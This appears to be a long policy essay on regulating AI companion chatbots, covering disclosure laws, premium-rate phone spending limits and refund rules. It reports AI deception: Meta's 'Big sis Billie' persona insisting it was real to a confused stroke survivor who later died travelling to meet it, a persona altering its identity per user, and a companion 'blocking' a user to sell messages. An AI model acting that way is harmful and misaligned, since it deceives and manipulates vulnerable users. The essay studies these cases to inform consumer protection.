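JDI Dating's logo and OnlyFans' mention of third parties both relied on terms and conditions that a man reading a flirtatious message has little reason to open. The FTC's order against JDI dealt with this by requiring an unavoidable notice before customers enrolled. But a notice about the whole site does not show which members are invented. Identifying them requires a label on the profile or in the conversation, where the customer decides whether to answer.

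Someone may chat with a companion app for free for weeks before it offers her a subscription. A notice on the first day comes before payment, but she may not be thinking about it when she pays. This is probably the best argument for repeating the notice.

### The rules now in force

California's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), has applied since 1 January 2026. It requires a "clear and conspicuous" notice only if a reasonable person would otherwise take the chatbot for a human. The law does not explain how to apply this test. A briefing by the law firm Skadden, *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025), suggests that cautious companies give the notice anyway.

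Under California's SB 243, a company that knows a user is a minor must always disclose that the chatbot is AI. It must also remind the minor, at least every three hours of a continuing conversation, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. An earlier draft would have required a notice to every user at the start and every three hours, according to the California State Assembly's bill analysis, *SB 243*.

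New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025, two months before California's, according to LexBlog. It covers users of any age, whatever they already believe about who or what they are talking to. AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025) defines an AI companion rather narrowly, as a system that remembers earlier conversations, asks unprompted questions about emotions and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters. An app that never asked such questions might fall outside the law.

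Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The EU postponed some other parts of the Act this year but did not change the substance of the transparency duties, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains. People must be told that they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious, according to *AI Act update* from FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation. The European Commission's guidelines give this exception only a limited scope, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* notes, so a companion company would be unwise to rely on it. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission intends them to shape enforcement by national authorities, according to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update*.

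| Law | Whom the company must tell | When | Who can act on a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243, general rule | Users, if a reasonable person would think the chatbot human | The law sets no time or frequency | Anyone the breach injures, for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| California SB 243, minors | Users the company knows are under 18 | Once, then at least every three hours | The same |
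| New York | All users | At the start of an interaction, at most once a day, then at least every three hours | The attorney general, for up to $15,000 a day |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Anyone dealing directly with the system, unless it is obviously AI | By the first interaction at the latest | National authorities, with fines of up to €15 million or, if higher, 3% of worldwide turnover, according to SAIG |

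SB 243 relies on private lawsuits and gives no regulator the power to fine. An adult who knew she was talking to software would struggle to show that a missing notice had injured her. New York's attorney general can enforce that state's companion law without finding an injured user, but users who are harmed cannot sue under the law itself.

The three-hour reminders will probably reach few people. A New Yorker who talks to a companion for two hours every evening gets one notice a day and never a reminder. The same is true of someone who opens the app 20 times a day for ten minutes at a time, unless a court treats those visits as a single continuing interaction. The reminders mainly reach people who talk for very long stretches, who may be the most attached and least need the information.

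California's reminders for minors may also lapse for six months. A second law, SB 1119, deletes them from SB 243 with no date for the change, and new California laws usually take effect on the following 1 January. The replacement rules don't start until 1 July 2027, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). They require a notice in language suited to children, repeated "periodically during extended interactions", but set no interval. They also limit how long children can chat, Lecher reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026) when the governor signed the bill in September.

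### A chatbot that claimed to be real

Thongbue Wongbandue, known as Bue, was a 76-year-old former chef in New Jersey who had had a stroke and had recently got lost in his own neighbourhood. In March 2025 he packed a bag to visit a friend in New York, who was in fact Big sis Billie, a chatbot persona Meta had created for Facebook Messenger. Bue fell while hurrying to catch a train and died three days later. In *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, Horwitz (2025) reconstructed the events from the chat transcript, which the family shared with Reuters.

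The chat opened with a notice that AI generated the messages, but Billie's first few texts pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" appeared below Billie's name in smaller type. The profile picture had a blue check mark beside it, which Meta uses to show that a profile is authentic. When Bue repeatedly asked whether Billie was real, the chatbot replied, "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" It then gave him a street address and a door code.

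The chatbot had told Bue what he wanted to hear, "which is fine," his daughter Julie said, "but why did it have to lie?" She believes he would probably have stayed at home if it had not claimed to be real. Bue's confusion makes his case unusual, but Meta's internal chatbot standards, which ran to more than 200 pages, did not restrict bots from telling users they were real people. Four months after his death, Meta's personas were still telling a Reuters reporter that they were real. Meta declined to comment on the death or explain why it allowed such claims.

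The first California and New York laws might not have saved Bue, even if they had applied in New Jersey at the time. The transcript is about a thousand words long, so he would probably never have reached a three-hour reminder. Meta could have argued that the line at the top met New York's requirement for a notice at the start. In California, it could have argued that the letters "AI" were enough for a reasonable person, although they were not enough for Bue. The JDI order was stricter than either law on the point that mattered in Bue's case, because it did not let the company contradict its own notice.

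According to Tobey and colleagues, Washington's law, which takes effect in 2027, will require companies to prevent their chatbots from expressly presenting themselves as human to any user. Several other states have this rule only for minors. California will join them in July 2027, when companies that admit children must take reasonable measures to stop companions from claiming to be human, conscious or capable of emotion.

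New York goes further for minors in a second law, which the governor signed on 28 October 2026, according to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. From January, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) will ban companions from suggesting to minors that they are human, are alive or have human emotions. The ban covers fictional characters, so a companion could not play a human hero in a teenager's story. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told LaCasse that the law leaves it unclear where ordinary conversation ends and banned behaviour begins.

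A ban as broad as New York's would take something from adults who want the fiction, such as a woman who calls her companion her husband and presumably does not want it to keep saying that it is not a man. A narrower rule would let a companion stay in character until the user sincerely asks whether it is human. Software would sometimes misjudge whether the user was sincere, much as phone-sex operators must sometimes have misjudged what a caller believed. But Bue's was not a close case, because he had asked several times and had told the chatbot that he had had a stroke and was confused.

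Some false statements would be harder to cover. According to Fortune (2025), another Meta persona, Liz, presented itself as queer and black to a writer named Attiah but as Italian American to her white friend. Attiah knew that Liz was an AI and questioned it about its creators, but she found out that its life story changed with its audience only by comparing notes with her friend, which most companion users would have no occasion to do.

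### Dating sites and creators' accounts

Disclosure is most useful where customers pay because they think a person is writing. If JDI ran its sites today, a language model could answer every message a member sent to HeidiHi, and the member would be less likely to notice that she was invented. The EU waives disclosure where the use of AI is obvious, but that exception could hardly apply on a site full of real members. California's test for requiring disclosure also looks easy to meet, because a reasonable person would take HeidiHi for a human. A label on her profile identifying her as AI would keep members from subscribing in the belief that she was real.

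Sellers also have a reason to avoid such labels. *A pilot study of human–AI conversational interaction* cites earlier research in which people expected more interaction from an agent when they were told it was human. A dating site that labelled its software would presumably lower its customers' expectations and so lose some subscriptions.

AI replies in a creator's name involve the same false belief, but it is less clear who has to correct it. SB 243 puts that duty on whoever makes a "companion chatbot platform" available. OnlyFans, which bans chatbot-written messages, would presumably deny that it runs such a platform. An agency that uses FlirtFlow controls the chatbot but does not own the site. Botly's users could argue that the fan is dealing with the person who presses "send".

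A regulator would also have to find out which messages software had written. Article 50 might help, because it also requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable form. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). A fan would not see this mark, but a platform could look for it if it survived being copied into a message.

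Hired chatters fall outside all these laws, because the laws apply only to AI. It would have made no difference to the fan who drove 400 miles to meet Alanya whether a worker or a chatbot had told him she loved him. A better notice for these sites would say that the creator is not writing the messages, whether a person or software writes them. If the agency head Bjorn Olsen is right that fans get the attention they signed up for, he should lose few customers by posting such a notice.

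### Users who already know

Someone who designs a partner on Replika is usually not mistaken about what it is. *Beyond humanism*, an article about relationships between people and chatbots, observes that users can know they are talking to a computer and still feel they are talking to "someone". According to an essay on the Uehiro Oxford Institute's blog, a short warning probably can't protect people from this tendency, and even better-designed measures may fail.

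Ordinary assistants can produce attachment too. *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025) followed people who used one over time. Of the 45 whose measured attachment rose, 18 said they had become emotionally attached to the AI, and six of those described it as a friend they could trust for advice and share feelings with. Another 21 denied any emotional attachment, citing reasons such as its unnatural style, text-only interface and limited emotional intelligence. Companion companies are trying to remove these barriers, and a notice that the product is AI would not restore them.

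Much of the distress that companion users report also has little to do with mistaking the software for a person. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), one participant complained to an AI companion, "I used to receive messages, gifts, flowers, and poems from you". The user was upset that the companion had changed, and would have been just as upset if told it was software. The researchers found emotional dependence alongside harm to the relationship 25 times in their material, so the two often appear together, but the count doesn't establish which causes the other.

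Article 50 is meant to reduce "the risk of deception and manipulation", according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). Disclosure is much better suited to reducing deception than manipulation. In the farewell experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, participants presumably knew that Jessie was a chatbot, but a hint that it had one more thing to say still kept them talking.

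### Whether reminders can do harm

Public health and media researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that compulsory reminders that a chatbot is not human could deepen the distress of people who are already isolated, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. As The Independent explains their reasoning, a person who confides in a chatbot because she is upset may be upset again by the reminder that it is fundamentally different and separate from her. Laestadius also considers it a mistake to assume that reminders will greatly reduce the risks for people who knowingly seek out a chatbot.

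The argument is plausible. *From Reliance to Overreliance* found that participants who had shared their private lives with a companion could become sad when its response was not what they expected. A legally required reminder in the middle of a confession might well have a similar effect. But Laestadius and Campos-Castillo published an opinion paper, not an experiment, and they accept that reminders may be useful in some contexts. They also call for research on how reminders affect emotional dependence and which wording works best, according to Michigan State University (2026). Neither the harm they warn about nor the benefit legislators hope for has been proven yet.

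An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers could give some users of a companion regular reminders and others none, then compare their attachment, distress, hours of use and spending over several months. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes ways to measure attachment. Each week, participants rated how connected they felt to an AI and how sad they were that the week's conversations were over. At the end of the study, the researchers told them the servers would shut down and let them choose between saying goodbye to the AI and leaving at once.

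Legislators also cannot write a rule only for people who know they are talking to an AI, because some users will be as confused as Bue and a company may not be able to tell which ones. An opening notice takes a well-informed user a few seconds to read, and usually comes before she has begun to confide in anyone. For adults, the case for that notice is therefore much stronger than the case for repeating it every three hours, and banning chatbots from contradicting it would probably protect more people than either.

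Where the law requires reminders, companies have some room to make them gentler. Laestadius asks when reminders should pause to protect a user's mental health, but New York's law has no exception for a user in crisis. It requires a notice at least every three hours, so a company could send one earlier, at a calmer point in the conversation. The notice must state that the user is not communicating with a human, but the law prescribes no other wording.

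## Price notices, spending alerts and forced disconnection

Someone who knows her companion is software can still lose track of how much she spends on it. Callers to paid phone lines had the same problem. The United States required sellers to announce the price before they started charging for a call. The United Kingdom went further by also requiring alerts during the call and setting a point at which the seller has to stop charging.

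The British limits apply to spending, but on a line that charges by the minute they also limit time, because £40 buys a predictable number of minutes. Under a flat monthly fee, the amount a user spends does not depend on how long they talk.

### The 900-Number Rule

The FTC's 900-Number Rule took effect on 1 November 1993. According to a guide by FTC staff, advertisers had to put the price next to the phone number, in figures at least half as large. Half size might be too small to read in a classified advertisement, so there the price had to be larger. On television, the price had to stay on screen for as long as the number did, and in most cases a voice also had to read it out. Advertisers could not distract viewers from the price, for example by flashing something else on the screen.

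An advertisement for a 10-minute recording at $2.95 a minute also had to give the total price, $29.50, so callers did not have to guess how long the call would last. Sellers of live conversation did not have to give a total, since nobody could know the length in advance. People who rang chat lines, where a call could go on for hours, saw only the price per minute. A British rule on broadcast advertising has a similar gap. It requires a warning about services that normally involve a call of five minutes or more, but exempts live and virtual chat, according to *Changes to the rules on premium-rate telephone service advertising*, a consultation by CAP and BCAP, the bodies that write the UK's advertising codes.

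Callers to a 900 number first heard a free message that named the seller, described the service and gave the price. After a tone, they had three seconds to hang up without being charged. Sellers could instead ask callers to press a key, as long as they made clear that pressing it meant agreeing to pay.

Calls that could not cost more than $2 in total needed no opening message. The Los Angeles Times' *FTC Adopts Strict Rules for 900 Numbers* (1993) at first gave the threshold as $2 for the first minute, then printed a correction. A line that charged 50 cents a minute qualified for the exemption if it cut callers off after four minutes. The exemption gave sellers a mild reason to keep calls short, but those who wanted hour-long calls were unlikely to use it.

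Sellers could also let repeat callers skip the message, though they had to disable this option for at least 30 days after raising the price. This was sensible if the only problem was that callers did not know the price, but those most likely to skip the message were regular callers, who were also the most likely to have run up large bills.

The Rule set no maximum price or spending limit. Mike Heffer of Consumer Action, a consumer group in San Francisco, told the Los Angeles Times he was disappointed that the FTC had not regulated rates, as California did for 900 calls within the state.

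The effect of the notices is hard to determine. By one estimate, revenue from 900 lines had already fallen from $880 million in 1991 to $550 million in 1992, before the Rule existed. William Burrington, an industry spokesman, said the coming regulations had already driven out "the handful of bad actors". The FCC's earlier price-message rule and the industry's bad reputation may also have contributed to the decline. Complaints about 900 numbers fell sharply after 1993, but some sellers had moved to toll-free and foreign numbers.

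### Alerts and limits in Britain

Britain's current limits are in *The Regulation of Premium Rate Services Order 2024*, which Ofcom made in October 2024 and which took effect on 1 February 2025. Text chat and calls have separate limits.

Article 32 deals with "virtual chat", in which customers exchange text messages or pictures. The seller must send a free text message each time the customer spends another £10. If each message costs £1.50, the first notice follows the seventh message. Each notice must be separate from the chat and from any advertising, and must explain how to stop.

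Under Ofcom's draft of the Order, which changed only slightly on this point before it became law, the seller has to state the amount charged since the last notice, but not the customer's total spending. A customer who has spent £500 may therefore have received 50 messages, each reporting about £10, and would have to add them up to find the total.

Action 4 Limited told Ofcom's consultation that it was worried about sending free notices while a customer was using the service. Ofcom replied in *The future regulation of phone-paid services* (2024) that chat consists of separate messages, with enough time between them to send a notice. That answer would apply equally to typed conversations with an AI companion.

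The limits on calls are stricter. They were in article 48 of the draft but are in article 46 of the final Order, where article 48 deals with age checks. They cover chat lines, live entertainment, professional advice and sexual services. On a line that costs £1.50 a minute, they work like this:

| Time on the call | Amount spent | What the seller must do |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | £15 | Tell the caller |
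| 20 minutes | £30 | Tell the caller, and stop charging unless he expressly agrees to go on |
| 26 minutes 40 seconds | £40 | Tell the caller and stop charging |
| The caller rings again | £0 | Start the count again |

The £30 step is probably the most useful of these, because the charges stop unless the caller says he wants to continue, whereas at £15 he keeps paying unless he hangs up.

The last row shows the weakness of these limits. A caller who wants to talk for three hours can do so in seven calls, for £270. He will have to agree to continue at least six times, but article 46 does not prevent him from spending the money. The limits also apply only to the seller's charge. The caller's phone company adds its own access charge, so even a single call can cost more than £40.

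The draft does not say who should ask the caller for consent at £30. If the seller leaves this to the operator, then to refuse, the caller has to tell the woman he has been talking to that he does not want to pay for more time with her. A better rule for AI companions would have the app ask in plain words, outside the conversation, as article 32 already requires for text chat. Otherwise the character could ask, and sound hurt if the user refused.

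### Why the limits changed

Before July 2015, sellers had to end a live chat or sexual call once it had cost £30. PhonepayPlus, the regulator at the time, then introduced a notice at £15 and a request for consent at £30, and raised the cut-off to £45.

Ofcom's *Approval of the PhonepayPlus Code of Practice (thirteenth Edition)* (2015) explains that the maximum price of a call from a landline was about to rise from £1.28 to £3 a minute, before VAT. Ofcom also wanted phone-paid services to be able to compete with other ways of paying. PhonepayPlus moved the sums out of its code of practice so that it could change them more quickly, after a consultation.

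The higher limit allowed less call time at the top price, so it was less of a concession to sellers than it looks. With VAT at 20%, £30 bought nearly 20 minutes at the old maximum price, while £45 bought only 12 and a half minutes at the new one. A regulator that sets a limit in money has to revisit it whenever prices change to keep the permitted call time the same.

By 2024 the limit was £40, and the seller still had to end the call when the charges reached it. The new Order removed that duty and requires only that the charges stop. When BT pointed out the change during the consultation, Ofcom answered that the harm lay in paying more than £40, and that it saw no need to forbid sellers from continuing the call for free. It expected most sellers to hang up anyway.

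Chat lines that pay an operator for her time have an obvious reason to end the call when the charges stop. An AI companion probably costs less than 50 cents an hour to run, so a company could afford to let the conversation finish without charging for the extra time. This would protect the user's money without cutting her off while she was confiding something. Ofcom's change made little difference to phone lines but would suit AI companions well.

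### Whether limits work

The best British figures come from another kind of premium-rate service. Some companies connect callers to an organisation that they could have rung directly for less. In September 2023 the Phone-paid Services Authority limited these calls to £40 as part of a set of new rules. Ofcom reported the results:

| | Before the rules | After the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints per month | 38 | 3 |
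| Estimated harm to consumers per year | £10 million | £3.3 million |
| Consumer spending | | 75% lower |

The £40 limit can explain only a small part of these large falls. After the rules took effect, 95% of the calls had a one-off charge of at most £6, far below the limit. The other new rules probably mattered more, unless the limit helped persuade sellers to switch to one-off charges. The Communications Consumer Panel and its sister committee for older and disabled people supported the limit but warned that a single £40 call could push someone on a tight budget into debt.

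The callers also differed from people who use chat lines. They wanted to reach a particular organisation and not to keep talking to the intermediary, so they had every reason to hang up once they understood the price. The results are therefore good evidence that regulators can reduce accidental spending, but they provide little information about people who are paying for companionship.

Ofcom could learn more about chat lines from sellers' records. Under the Order, sellers must keep written evidence that customers agreed to their charges, which would seem to include the agreement at £30, and Ofcom can demand information from them. It could count how many callers refuse to continue at £30, and how many of those who reach £40 ring back within a few minutes. If most of them ring back, the limit mainly interrupts callers, but if few do, even a limit that is easy to get round may be worth having.

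### Limits that do not start again

Germany's Telecommunications Act allows premium-rate services to charge at most €3 a minute and requires the phone company to disconnect calls charged by the minute after 60 minutes. One call can cost up to €180, nearly four times the British limit. There are exceptions for callers who have identified themselves to the provider beforehand. A German caller can ring again after being cut off, as Talkabout's teenagers could after 10 minutes.

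The price ceiling still applies after a redial. With a ceiling of €3 a minute, three hours cost at most €540, however many calls the customer makes. But a price ceiling can also make a long conversation affordable for someone who would otherwise have stopped.

A monthly limit deals with redialling more directly because it does not restart with each call. Under the British Order, a seller may not charge a child more than £5 for a single purchase or £20 in a month. Ofcom chose not to set a monthly limit for adults who ring chat lines.

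Adults can set their own spending limits. Before customers sign a contract, British mobile companies must let them set a limit on their bill, according to the law firm Wiggin's *When in roam or not*. The company must warn customers before they reach the limit and cannot charge them above it. Someone who is lonely at midnight may find it easier to keep to a limit he set at the start of the month, when no one was waiting for his reply, than to refuse to spend another £10. But customers have to foresee a problem to set a limit, and those who need one most may not think of it.

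### Whether the British limits cover a chatbot

A company that sells an AI companion in Britain would probably escape these limits, even if it charged its customers by the minute.

A service counts as premium-rate only if the customer pays for it through the company that provides their phone or internet connection, so Replika's customers who pay by card through an app store are outside the Order. But many people charge app purchases to their phone bills, and Ofcom confirmed that the Order can cover these purchases. Ofcom's *Quick guide to premium rate services (PRS)* mentions chat lines and dating apps among the services that customers can pay for this way. Two users could therefore buy the same pack of tokens, and the Order might protect only the one who charged it to a phone bill.

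That protection would be fairly basic. The seller would have to send a receipt, and a subscriber could cancel at any time. The spending alerts depend on further definitions, which Ofcom wrote with people in mind.

By definition, a virtual chat service allows at least two consumers to exchange messages without knowing beforehand who else will take part. A chatbot user is the only consumer in the conversation, so the £10 notices would not apply. Read literally, the definition would also exclude a man texting one paid operator, because she is working and is not a consumer. The definition of a chat line requires at least three consumers and a call.

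The limits of £15, £30 and £40 can also apply to live entertainment and sexual services, but only when the customer uses them through a call, which excludes typed conversation. Ofcom's draft defines a call as a connection "allowing speech communication between two or more persons in real time". A phone line allows two people to speak even if a chatbot answers it, so the limits may well cover a sexual chatbot on a premium-rate number. Live entertainment, however, has to take place in a call between at least two persons, and it is not clear that a chatbot counts as a person.

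| Companion | £10 notices | Limits at £15, £30 and £40 |
|---|---|---|
| Any kind, paid for by card | No | No |
| Typed chat on a phone bill | No, there is only one consumer | No, there is no call |
| Sexual voice chat on a premium-rate number | No | Probably |
| Other voice chat on a premium-rate number | No | Doubtful, unless the software counts as a person |

The Order would therefore be more likely to protect a man who rings a chatbot for sex than a widow who rings one to talk about her day, even if both spent the same amount. Parliament or Ofcom could amend the definitions to refer to a conversation with "a person or an automated system". Extending the limits to companions that customers pay for by card would need a different law.

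The American 900-Number Rule has the same problem, because it exempts phone calls that customers charge to most credit cards. It also exempts calls made under a prior agreement that meets several conditions. An AI companion company could therefore avoid the rule by charging customers' credit cards, even if it offered its service by phone.

### A companion that sells tokens

Spending alerts suit this kind of product because users can easily lose track of what they have spent. All five apps that Rauh and colleagues audited had their own currencies. Suppose a companion app sold 1,000 tokens for £20 and charged 10 tokens for each spoken reply. Each reply would cost 20p, but the user would see only a price of 10 tokens.

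A legislator who wanted to copy the £10 notices would have to decide whether the user spends her money when she buys tokens or when she uses them. If buying counts, a £20 pack takes her past two thresholds before the companion has answered her, and she gets no notice during the next 100 replies. If use counts, she gets a notice after every 50 replies, when it is more helpful, but the company already has her money. If she then refused to continue, she would be left with tokens she could not use, unless the company had to buy them back.

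Showing the price in pounds next to the price in tokens would solve part of this. The app could also display how much the user has spent on tokens that month, and ask her to approve the price in pounds before selling her another pack. None of this is technically difficult, since the company already records every purchase. Any limit would have to apply per day or per month, because an app conversation doesn't have a clear beginning and end like a phone call, and a user can close the app and resume the same conversation a minute later.

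Alerts will help less when the user knows what she is paying for. One participant in Chen and Hiniker's interviews paid for extra messages to make up with an AI boyfriend who had "blocked" her. A notice at £10 would have shown her how much she had spent on the quarrel, but it would not have given her a way to end it without paying. A firm limit would have stopped the spending but left the quarrel unresolved, at least until the next month. For a user in her position, a limit she had set herself on a calmer day seems better than one that takes her by surprise. The company could also let the character make up with her for free.

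### A companion with a flat fee

A Replika subscriber who pays $14.99 a month and talks for five hours a day, or about 150 hours a month, pays about 10 cents an hour. On a phone line at £1.50 a minute, those hours would cost £13,500 and take at least 338 calls, because charges on each call stop at £40. With the flat fee, she would pass a £10 threshold about once a month, when the subscription renewed, and would be notified of a price she already knew.

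She has saved a great deal of money and may be less lonely, but a consumer regulator may still have reason to worry. Parents and MPs complained that Talkabout's bills were enormous and that teenagers were missing school to stay on the line. A flat fee solves the first problem but may make the second worse, because the user no longer has a financial reason to stop.

The Order's subscription rules would not help her much either. Sellers must remind customers of a continuing subscription shortly before each anniversary. A reminder helps someone who has forgotten she is still paying for a companion, but not someone who talks to it every night.

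She would learn more from a notice about time. The company could send her a monthly statement showing how many hours she had spent in conversation, how many of them were after midnight and how the total compared with the month before. She might be surprised, or she might decide that the time was well spent. The statement would not interrupt a conversation or imply that she had done something wrong. But its effect on users is unknown, and it would expose sensitive information if someone else in the household opened it.

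### Rules that count hours

Lawmakers have mostly chosen to make companies interrupt the conversation instead. California requires reminders every three hours for minors, and New York requires them for everyone. In December 2025 China's internet regulator published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personality and emotional interaction. The rules would require companies to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use.

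A person who talks to her companion from eight until half past ten every evening would get a reminder each night under the Chinese draft's two-hour rule, but none under a three-hour rule. Both rules count only continuous use, so they may miss someone who makes many short visits. Reminders based on total daily use would cover both patterns.

Neither a two-hour nor a three-hour reminder ends the conversation. The British notice at £15 is similar, since a caller can ignore it by staying on the line. A legislator could instead copy the £30 step and require the companion to pause after a set time unless the user chose to continue. Agreeing would take only a moment, but the user would have to make a decision.

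Forced disconnection is the strongest of these measures, and it raises a problem Oftel faced with Talkabout, which is that the heaviest users may include those who benefit most. A daily limit could also cut off a user in distress. A legislature that wanted a daily limit for adults would need an exception for such moments, and the company would have to recognise them.

Companies' responses to a usage limit would depend on how they charge. A company that sells messages or advertisements would lose income whenever the limit took effect. A company that charges a flat fee might even welcome a two-hour limit, because it would save on computing and lose nothing as long as users kept their subscriptions. Users who reached the limit could switch to another companion, or to a general assistant such as ChatGPT, unless the limit applied across apps. Enforcing it across apps would require companies to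 identify their users and share records of their use, which is a lot of surveillance to make an adult take a break.

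## Refunds, compensation and the companies that carry the payment

Alerts and limits only help customers who are still deciding whether to pay. Someone who finds an unexpected charge on last month's bill needs a refund, and her chances of getting one depend a good deal on who is holding the money. On the old paid phone lines, the phone company held it, collecting from callers and paying the seller later. The phone company could cancel a charge without the seller's agreement or stop carrying the seller's calls.

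### Disputing a 900-number charge

The 900-Number Rule gave American callers the right to dispute a charge. According to the FTC's *Complying with the 900-Number Rule* (2013), customers had 60 days from the first bill containing a mistake to report it to the company that sent the bill. That company had to finish its review within two billing cycles or 90 days, whichever came first. Until then, nobody, including the seller, could try to collect the disputed sum or report the customer to a credit agency for withholding it.

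A company that broke this procedure lost the right to collect up to $50 of each disputed charge, even if the customer owed it. That covered the full charge for a $30 call, but less than half of the $120 charge for an hour at $2 a minute.

The Rule listed eight kinds of billing error, including calls not made from the customer's phone, charges above the advertised price and services that the seller had misrepresented. But customers could not dispute a charge on the grounds that their child had made the call without permission or that the conversation had been disappointing. The Rule also did not help callers who had known the price, enjoyed the conversation and later regretted the call.

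Even a successful dispute did not always cancel the debt. The phone company could credit the customer's account, but the seller could still try to collect the money directly. Most sellers presumably gave up, since few calls cost enough to justify a lawsuit.

Customers could also abuse this right. In Canada, the consumer group PIAC found from phone companies' data that the most common complaint about 900 charges, by far, was that nobody had made the call. Some of those customers were surely right, but others may not have known that their teenager had called, or may have denied their own calls because a spouse would see the bill. A phone company knew when a call had started and ended but not who had made it. An AI companion company has the whole conversation, so it could more easily show that the customer had used the service, but it would have to show a bank that very private conversation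 to defend a $10 charge.

### Britain's compensation fund

Britain tried to help the parents whom the American rule did not cover. In January 1989 the Monopolies and Mergers Commission reported that telephone customers had too little control over premium-rate charges on their bills, and recommended a compensation scheme for chat lines. In March, British Telecom (BT) announced that it would suspend the lines, according to LBC/IRN's *Chatines banned by BT* (1989). From December, live services could operate only under a code of practice that the head of Oftel had recognised.

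Eric Forth, a junior trade minister, described the scheme in a debate recorded in Hansard (1990). Service providers had to pay into a fund large enough to compensate subscribers who faced large bills because someone had used their phone without permission. An adjudicator, Sir John Bailey, decided the claims. If he found no firm evidence either way, he would normally give the customer the benefit of the doubt.

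That last rule mattered because parents can rarely prove that they did not allow a call. But the fund covered only unauthorised use, so a lonely man who had run up his own bill could not claim.

Terry Lewis, the MP who had campaigned against Talkabout, called the scheme ludicrous. He argued that no service was worth having if it needed a compensation fund to make it legitimate, and that the trade survived only because people stole calls at home or at work. He mentioned household bills of up to £7,000 and a business that owed £19,000 because of one employee's obsession with chat lines. He also described a fraud in which people broke into a building, rang a chat line, left the phone off the hook for hours and shared the takings with the line's owner.

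The fund still had some merit, because it made the firms that profited from unauthorised calls pay for them, which BT's monitors and price recordings had not done. The fraud Lewis described is harder to deal with. A fund would repay the victim, but if every provider contributed, honest firms would bear part of the cost of a dishonest firm's fraud.

By July 1991 the fund also covered other live services, though not recorded messages (Hansard, 1991). How well it worked is unclear. When an MP asked how much money the scheme had collected and how it had spent it, the minister told him to ask the independent trustees who ran the funds (Hansard, 1992). The fund's effect on the trade is equally unclear, because Oftel's head decided to withdraw his recognition of the code for one-to-one services within eight months of approving it. Those services had presumably returned under a new code by 1991,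 since the scheme then included them.

### Call barring and the PIN

Lewis preferred to block premium-rate services on every phone until the subscriber had requested them on a signed form. He predicted that this would kill the trade "stone dead overnight".

BT, by contrast, at first made the lines available unless the subscriber barred them. According to a ministerial answer in Hansard (1991), barring worked only on digital exchanges, so whether a customer could use it depended on where she lived as well as on whether she knew about it. Barring also required a way to tell these calls from others, which is why American lines shared the 900 prefix and BT reserves numbers beginning with 09 for controlled services. A household can then block the whole range and still make ordinary calls.

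On 25 July 1994 BT began requiring callers to request a PIN before they could use adult services. The results were close to what Lewis had predicted. Within about three weeks, a company called Chattabox had cut its staff from 70 to four, according to *Chattabox accuses BT* (Fagan, 1994). Its director, Sue Horwood, said that only about five firms were left, down from more than 30 at the industry's peak. By her count, people had requested 20,000 application forms but BT had issued only 5,500 PINs. BT said that it did not recognise her figures, and that the 6,000 PINs it had issued matched demand.

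If Horwood was even roughly right, there are two likely explanations. Many of the old callers may have been using a phone that someone else paid for, in which case the PIN protected the bill payer. Or they may have paid their own bills but been too embarrassed to ask BT for permission to ring a sex line, in which case the PIN drove away willing adults. Neither side's figures show which was more common.

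AI companions have no number range that can be barred. An app store charge looks much the same on a card statement whether it paid for a companion, a game or a meditation course, so a bank cannot block companion purchases without blocking the others too. The app store could, because it has a record of which app each payment is for. It could let account owners switch off purchases in all companion apps, which would be less embarrassing than applying to BT for a PIN.

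### Holding the seller's money

A refund is hard to get once the seller has been paid and has disappeared. In 2005 British regulators were dealing with "rogue diallers", programs that secretly connected a computer's modem to a premium-rate number, much as the FTC had alleged in the Audiotex case. Phone companies typically paid the sellers once or twice a week. Ofcom reported that this made it very difficult for ICSTIS, the premium-rate regulator, to identify a breach and act before the money was paid out.

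ICSTIS proposed that phone companies should hold the money for at least 30 days after each call, and Ofcom approved the change that August, according to MarkJ (2005), in *ICSTIS's Rogue Dialler Clamp Down*. AT&T was already typically taking about two months to pay its sellers in 1990, as a matter of business. Thirty days is rather short for a household billed quarterly, because the seller may have the money before anyone sees the charge.

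Later rules put more responsibility on intermediary companies. Ofcom's *Approval of the PhonepayPlus Code of Practice (12th Edition)* explains that a code in effect from September 2011 barred providers from doing business with companies or individuals likely to harm consumers. The current British Order keeps this approach and requires firms to register, check their clients and the risks they pose, pay refunds by a deadline and hold back payouts for 30 days.

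The American rule imposed a milder version of the same duty. Service bureaus, which answered calls on the sellers' behalf, could be liable for violations they knew or should have known about. The FTC's guide says a high rate of disputed bills was enough to put a bureau on notice.

### BT Agilemedia

BT Agilemedia, a business unit of BT, connected premium-rate sellers to the phone network and had to check each seller before and during its contract. The Phone-paid Services Authority's *Case Report for BT Agilemedia* (2021) examines how it carried out these checks over about eight years.

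The case began when a member of the public complained about one seller, which the report calls Provider A. Investigators asked BT for its records, and BT found that it had never completed its checks on Provider A. It also discovered that it was doing business with another company, Provider C.

Employees had kept records of their checks on their own laptops. When they left, BT destroyed the laptops and the records with them. A spreadsheet meant to track risky clients had only one entry, because each new audit overwrote the last. Two of the policies staff were supposed to follow cited outdated editions of the regulator's code, one older than the other.

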